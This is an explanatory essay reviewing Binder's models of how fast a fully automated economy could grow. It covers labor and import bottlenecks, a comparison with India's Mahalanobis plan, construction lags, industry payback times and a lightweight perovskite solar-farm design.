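Forethought expects an earlier stage in which AI systems direct human workers, and argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In Binder's model, utilities take almost five years to grow eightfold even with no lags and every plant running round the clock. A tenfold rise within a few years would therefore have to come largely from better methods, because the country could not build enough new plants in that time.

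A shortage of workers limits growth more severely than a shortage of imported parts. A machine needs its imported parts only once, but if it needs a human operator, it needs one for as long as it runs. A fixed number of operators therefore caps total output, not just how much capital the economy can add each year.

In Binder's case where people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow to at most 20 times today's level, a little over four doublings. If half of all workers stayed in other jobs, such as nursing, teaching and performing, the limit would fall to ten times today's level.

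How quickly people can learn the remaining task may matter more than the ceiling. Suppose that 8 million of America's 160 million workers do this task now, and that training can raise their number by 20% a year. Output can then grow by only 20% a year, so it takes more than 16 years to rise 20-fold, and most other workers are not needed for much of that time. Training would hardly slow growth if the task were loading trucks, but 20% a year might be optimistic for a highly skilled task. Binder expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks before output reaches the ceiling, and slower growth would give them more time.

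Human-run companies can also be a bottleneck. A maker of chip equipment that has been through several slumps may prefer a long waiting list and higher prices to a second factory. The planner in Binder's model would build the factory, but in a market the automated sector would have to either persuade the company to expand or learn to make the equipment itself.

### Compared with Mahalanobis's plan

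Boianovsky (2015) argues in *Beyond capital fundamentalism* that planners in the 1950s adapted a growth formula to calculate how much capital a country required. Binder's transition model makes a similar calculation in far more detail, but it differs from Mahalanobis's plan in how it treats consumption and where the machines come from.

Mahalanobis accepted years of slower consumption growth in return for more consumption later, and the Indian government used taxes and controls to hold consumption down. In Binder's main case, total consumption stays at its current level. Investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, whereas China's investment rate peaked below 50%. Binder does not expect any country to go that far, and limiting investment to 50% of output, as shown in the table, adds little time.

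Some people could be worse off even if the total stays constant. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete with households for what factories can make. People who own shares in the new plants could afford the higher prices, but people who lost their jobs to robots might not. A reader of Part 1 made a similar objection, adding that soaring interest rates would hurt people who had to refinance their debts. In India the state decided who would consume less, but in an American boom that would depend on prices and wages unless the government stepped in.

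India got its first machines from abroad and soon ran out of foreign exchange. In Binder's model, the United States builds all the additional machines itself, so it needs no extra foreign exchange but gets no extra help from Japanese or German machine builders. A real boom would probably raise American machinery imports, as India's plan did. If Japan and Germany were converting their own economies at the same time, they would have fewer machines to sell.

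Sometimes a small outside input is enough to start a loop. In 1947 Japan was short of both coal and steel, and it had lost about a third of its production capacity in the war. Under a scheme that the economist Hiromi Arisawa proposed, the government gave imported heavy oil to the steelworks, sent their steel to the coal mines, and sent the coal back to the steelworks. Coal output reached 30 million tons that year, according to Yoshioka and Kawasaki, but the government paid for the program partly with money created by the central bank, which made inflation worse. Japan also already had the mines and steelworks, while most of the plants in Binder's transition do not exist yet.

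Both plans depend on forecasts of how much new plants will produce. Investment in Indian capital goods yielded only 55% of what Mahalanobis had assumed. If the same shortfall occurred in the simple model of an automated sector, the growth rate would fall to 55% of its expected value and each unit of output would take 1/0.55 times as much capital. The two changes cancel inside the logarithm, so the first doubling would take 8.2 years instead of 4.5.

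The recipes could also be too pessimistic. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* argues that today's methods are a poor guide because companies chose them when labor was expensive and interest rates were low. Better methods would speed up growth but also change which industries the economy needs. Morishima's paper at the meeting with Mahalanobis showed how new technology shifts the mix of industries that efficient plans approach. A country that had spent three years building plants for the old mix could not easily convert them.

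Machine builders would suffer most if the boom ended early. Equipment wears out at an estimated 10–20% a year (Part 1), so in an economy growing at 0.59 a year, 75–86% of equipment orders would be for expansion and the rest for replacements. If growth stopped, the machine plants would lose all the expansion orders at once, as the Ranchi complex did when India stopped building steelworks.

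## Which inputs can be dropped, and which set the pace

The estimates so far assume that an automated economy would keep buying what American industry bought in 2017, including office space, payroll services and trucks with cabs. In the third part of his series, Binder estimated that it could grow faster if it changed its methods but used no new technology, at a maximum rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

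### Inputs that only people need

Binder went through every line of the 2017 tables and removed what companies buy only because they employ people. A mining company, for example, may buy its workers lunch, rent offices for its managers and pay for payroll software, none of which digs ore. He cut offices, shops and hotels completely. He also took a tenth off the cost of factory buildings, vehicles and mobile machinery, to account for bathrooms, parking, cabs and dashboards.

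With construction lags included, these cuts raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, so the economy doubles in nine and a half months instead of twelve. The largest savings come from cutting office and commercial buildings. Binder trusts this cut most, and official records of how much office space each industry owns support it. Some of the smaller cuts are guesses, including the 10% cut to vehicles and the share of legal, accounting and consulting work that an automated company could do without, since it would still need audits and investment decisions.

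These cuts make the loop smaller but hardly any easier to close. An economy without offices needs less concrete and steel, which most large countries can already make. It still needs precision bearings and controllers, and it needs more chips because computers replace the office staff.

### Machines that wear out sooner

Companies buy durable equipment partly because interest rates are low. Suppose two machines do the same work, but one costs $100 and lasts 20 years while the other costs $60 and lasts five. The table shows the yearly payment that would cover each machine's price and interest over its life.

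| Interest rate | Durable machine | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $8 | $14 |
| 60% a year | $60 | $38 |

In an economy that could grow by 60% a year, money tied up in a machine could have earned 60% a year elsewhere, so a cheaper machine is the better choice. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, and the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of that time.

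The case for flimsier machines in a fast-growing economy is strong, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Binder let each kind of capital become cheaper and wear out faster, up to a limit, since a foundation still has to carry its load and a power line its current. At those limits, the growth rate rises by a little under 0.17 a year, and about half of the gain comes from factories and other commercial and industrial structures. The AI model Claude estimated the limits, and no measurements support them. Binder thought cutting the cost of all capital by 10% was probably a conservative assumption, but he was not sure that engineers could reach the limits.

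Disposable machines suit an economy that makes all its own parts much better than one that imports some of them. On constant export earnings, the importing country in the earlier example could maintain at most 400 durable machines, of which 5% wear out each year. It could maintain only 100 disposable machines, of which 20% wear out each year, and these would do the work of about 167 durable ones.

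### Older methods that tie up less capital

When Binder treated labor as free, the maximum growth rate calculated from the American tables for 1947 was more than twice the rate from the 2017 tables. Between those years, American manufacturers replaced workers with machinery. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of capital needed per unit of output, and the maximum growth rate depends on capital.

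Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of today's wage, so it would no longer be worth using as much machinery to save labor. The table compares two hypothetical steel mills with the same output.

| | Modern mill | Old mill |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $150 | $80 |
| Yearly wages if people do the work | $10 | $50 |
| Yearly cost with people, when capital costs 12% a year | $28 | $60 |
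| Yearly cost with robots, when capital costs 70% a year | $106 | $60 |

An automated economy could not rely on the methods of 1947 alone, because nobody then knew how to make robots or computer chips. Binder therefore imagined the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands, each using the methods of its own year. The islands can trade products that have changed little, such as aluminum and electricity. Each island has to supply its own construction and business services, which have changed too much to compare. All robots and computers come from the 2017 island.

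He then used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under fixed constraints, to find the fastest-growing combination of recipes. For 97 of the 398 products, the program could select among recipes from different years. An aluminum smelter on the 1972 island had to use 1972 construction and 1972 law firms, so the program could not combine the best features of several years in one plant. The fastest-growing combination used the oldest methods for many heavy materials and 1987 methods for most machinery.

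The evidence is best for products Binder could compare in physical units, such as tons of metal or kilowatt-hours. For most of the machinery, he had to compare sales adjusted for inflation, which is a poor way to tell whether a 1987 machine could do the job of a 2017 one. He also had to reconstruct the 1947 capital data, partly from the mix of assets industries owned in 1963. American companies had invested little during the Depression and worked their plants hard during the war, so part of the low capital per unit of output in 1947 may reflect old, heavily used equipment rather than a better method.

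Older methods also need more robots because they use more labor. In this model, the 1947 island needs fewer blast furnaces but relies more on the 2017 island's chips.

Binder also estimated the same effect another way, using economists' estimates of how readily companies replace capital with labor when wages fall. With this method, half of the industries cut their capital per unit of output by more than half. But those estimates come from small changes in wages, while his model cuts the cost of labor by more than 90%. He advised against taking the results too seriously.

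He also assumed that AI would run plants better. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others gets roughly 50% more from its inputs than the average plant. Binder assumed that better management and newer equipment could close about a third of that gap. This added little, partly because he assumed that half the improvement would save labor, which was already cheap.

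The table combines these changes. All the rates include robots, computing and the shortest construction lags Binder considered.

| Changes included | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 |
| No human-related inputs | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus older recipes compared in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| All the changes to 2017 methods | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
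| Older recipes for all 97 products, no human-related inputs, better management and cheaper capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

The eight-month end of Binder's range therefore rests on much better evidence than the four-month end. Binder also assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If consumption slowed growth by the same proportion as in his earlier calculation, doubling would take about 8 to 15 months. He did not recalculate the rising cost of mining for the new mix of methods.

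### Why construction lags matter more at high speed

Removing human-related inputs raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 with construction lags, and from 0.79 to about 1.15 without them. The gain is larger without lags because waiting for plants to open slows a fast-growing economy more than a slow-growing one.

Suppose that each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and that new capital takes *L* years to start work. The capital that starts work today then comes from what the economy produced *L* years ago. If the economy grows at a rate *g*, it was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(−*gL*), so

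*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*).

Capital that could grow at 200% a year with no lag grows at 113% with a half-year lag, because the economy half a year ago was 57% of its present size, and 57% of 200% is about 113%. If engineers doubled the capital's productivity, so that it could grow at 400% without a lag, growth would rise only to 171%. The economy would also grow more during each lag, which would cancel much of the improvement.

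| Growth rate with no lag | With a half-year lag | With a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 19% |
| 100% | 70% | 82% |
| 200% | 113% | 141% |
| 400% | 171% | 227% |
| 800% | 240% | 341% |

The lag hardly matters at 20% growth, but at 800%, cutting it from six months to three speeds up growth more than another doubling of productivity would.

Binder assumed that AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and match the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated. Some waits would remain, because concrete has to harden and the lining of a new furnace cracks if it heats too quickly. A wafer of advanced chips now spends about 90 days in production. Binder assumed AI could cut most production times to a third, which would still leave about a month for chips.

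### Payback times as limits on growth

An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, counting indirect inputs. For example, machine-tool makers need machine tools, and so do their suppliers of steel and motors. According to Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the machine-tool industry would take 0.079 years, or 29 days, to make all the machine tools that it and its suppliers use to produce its output. Even if every other input were free, its growth rate could not exceed 1/0.079 = 12.6 per year.

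The table gives the payback times and the growth limits they imply, first with today's energy sources and then for an economy that runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms. Robots do the work in both cases, and the figures exclude construction lags.

| Industry | Payback today, years | Growth limit | Payback with solar, years | Growth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.082 | 12.3 | 1.566 | 0.64 |
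| Oil and gas | 0.111 | 9.0 | 0.011 | 88.6 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 12.6 | 0.079 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 20.1 | 0.053 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 35.8 | 0.028 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

Solar electricity has a long payback time because nearly all the energy a solar farm needs goes into making its panels, frames and cables before it starts running. A gas plant takes less energy to build and burns fuel as it runs.

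The whole economy grows more slowly than any single limit because each limit treats everything else as free. In an invented economy that makes only machines and electricity, suppose that expanding yearly output by one unit takes these inputs:

| Expansion | Machines needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| One more machine a year | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One more unit of electricity a year | 1 | 1.5 |

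The machine industry's payback time is half a year, so it could grow at 200% a year if electricity were free. The electricity industry's is a year and a half, so it could grow at 67% a year if machines were free. Together they can grow at only 50%. If the economy makes 100 machines and 150 units of electricity a year, growing by 50% takes 25 machines and 37.5 units of electricity to expand machine making, and 75 machines and 112.5 units to expand electricity generation. That uses the whole year's output of both.

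When Binder used the real tables and made all energy free in the economy that runs on today's energy sources, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5. Machine tools, steel and the other capital goods together then limited growth, although each alone would allow a far higher rate.

At its rate of 0.48, the solar economy doubles in about 17 months. Binder writes elsewhere that doubling would take closer to two years than one in an economy that replaced fossil fuels at today's costs. Construction lags probably explain some of the difference.

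Independent studies give similar payback times for solar panels. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, for instance, puts the payback time of rooftop silicon panels in Europe at about a year. Such studies usually credit a panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity, which shortens the calculated payback time. If a power station turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, a panel that yields 1 unit of electricity a year is credited with 2.5 units of fuel energy. Binder counts only the electricity itself, which should give a somewhat longer payback time.

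### A solar farm made of plastic film

Because solar electricity set the tightest limit, Binder designed a solar power system that would take as little time as possible to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Most of the material in conventional panels is there to protect them for the roughly 25 years they have to last, whereas his panels would last one year.

The panel is a plastic film that machines would roll out over the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal that works in layers less than a thousandth of a millimeter thick. The film weighs about 100 grams per square meter, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Making a square meter takes about 4.1 million joules. That square meter delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

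Most of the energy goes into the rest of the system. In the version with batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the energy payback time is about ten days.

| Part of the system | Contribution to payback, days |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.4 |

The batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste almost half the energy they take in, but their main ingredient is iron ore, which takes very little energy to obtain. If the factories were next to the solar farm, the payback time would be about four days. A 3,000-kilometer power line would raise it to four weeks.

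Binder based these figures on the energy that industry uses today to make each kilogram of plastic, copper or aluminum. These per-kilogram values are the most reliable part of the calculation, because engineers know them well. The savings come from using much less material and don't depend on better chemistry.

The smelters and factories that build the system also take energy to make, so a ten-day payback does not mean the system could double in a week. A factory in a slow-growing economy spreads that energy over decades of production, but if the economy doubled every two weeks, the average factory would be only about three weeks old and would have had little production to spread it over.

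| Costs included | Shortest doubling time, days |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the solar power system | 7 |
| Lightweight factories as well | 13 |
| Construction and production lags as well | 16 |
| Factories as capital-intensive as today's, without lags | 32 |

Even the slowest of these is far quicker than the payback of an ordinary solar farm. A small input can still have a disproportionate effect. The silicon switches in the converters account for about 1% of the system's direct energy input, but the factories that make them account for 11% of the slowdown that Binder attributes to capital. Such a factory must run for 151 days to process as much energy as it took to build, compared with 16 days for an aluminum smelting cell.

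### What could go wrong with the design

No company makes this kind of double-layer perovskite cell on a large scale. Laboratory cells have reached an efficiency of 28%, and Binder assumed 25% for a large panel. But the thin film must last a year outdoors, which is demanding because moisture and heat damage perovskites. The batteries are even less certain. They need a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, but a year of service is 8,760 hours. The design would still work with a simpler catalyst, which would lower the batteries' efficiency from about 55% to 50%.

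A commenter on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the four hours of battery storage in Binder's earlier solar estimate was "not nearly enough" for reliable electricity. The new design stores about half a day's output, which is enough for the night but not for several cloudy days in a row. If each extra half day of storage added two days to the payback time, three days of storage would raise it from about 10 days to 20, still far below a year.

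The system also needs constant replacement. Supplying as much power as the world uses today would take more than 40 million tonnes of plastic film, roughly a tenth of the world's annual plastic production. Once growth slowed, the economy would have to remake and dispose of that much every year, or switch to longer-lasting panels. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would also run out well before solar farms covered most of the land, though Binder suggests that seawater could supply the iodine and a different type of cell could avoid the need for cesium.

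Claude helped design the system and estimated the weight and construction time of its factories. Binder compared the ten most important factories and fleets with their nearest equivalents in the 2017 tables. Most were one to six times lighter than today's, but the delivery vehicles were 19 times lighter because he assumed they would run around the clock. Nobody has published a rival design. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* identifies no other public attempt to work out in such detail what abundant AI labor could build.

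### Robots, vehicles and chips

If the design worked, energy would no longer limit an automated economy to doubling every year or two, but some other input could. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is more cautious about robots, vehicles and chips, whose supply chains are longer and need more advanced manufacturing. He could estimate the minimum material a power line needs from the current it carries, but there is no similarly simple method for a robot's gears or a chip factory's lenses. He has not calculated how fast those industries could copy themselves with better technology.

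The 2017 tables give a ten-day payback time for computing, but this figure comes from the same broad industry averages that can hide a missing lithography machine, so it does not settle whether computing would limit growth. The amount of computing that robots need is also uncertain. Commenting as djbinder, Binder accepted that growth could slow sharply if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he had assumed, though he expected falling costs to solve the problem soon.

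Forethought reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. That pace reflects how many robots companies wanted to buy rather than a physical limit, but there is still a large gap between it and a doubling every few weeks. Binder's solar calculation closes that gap only for energy.
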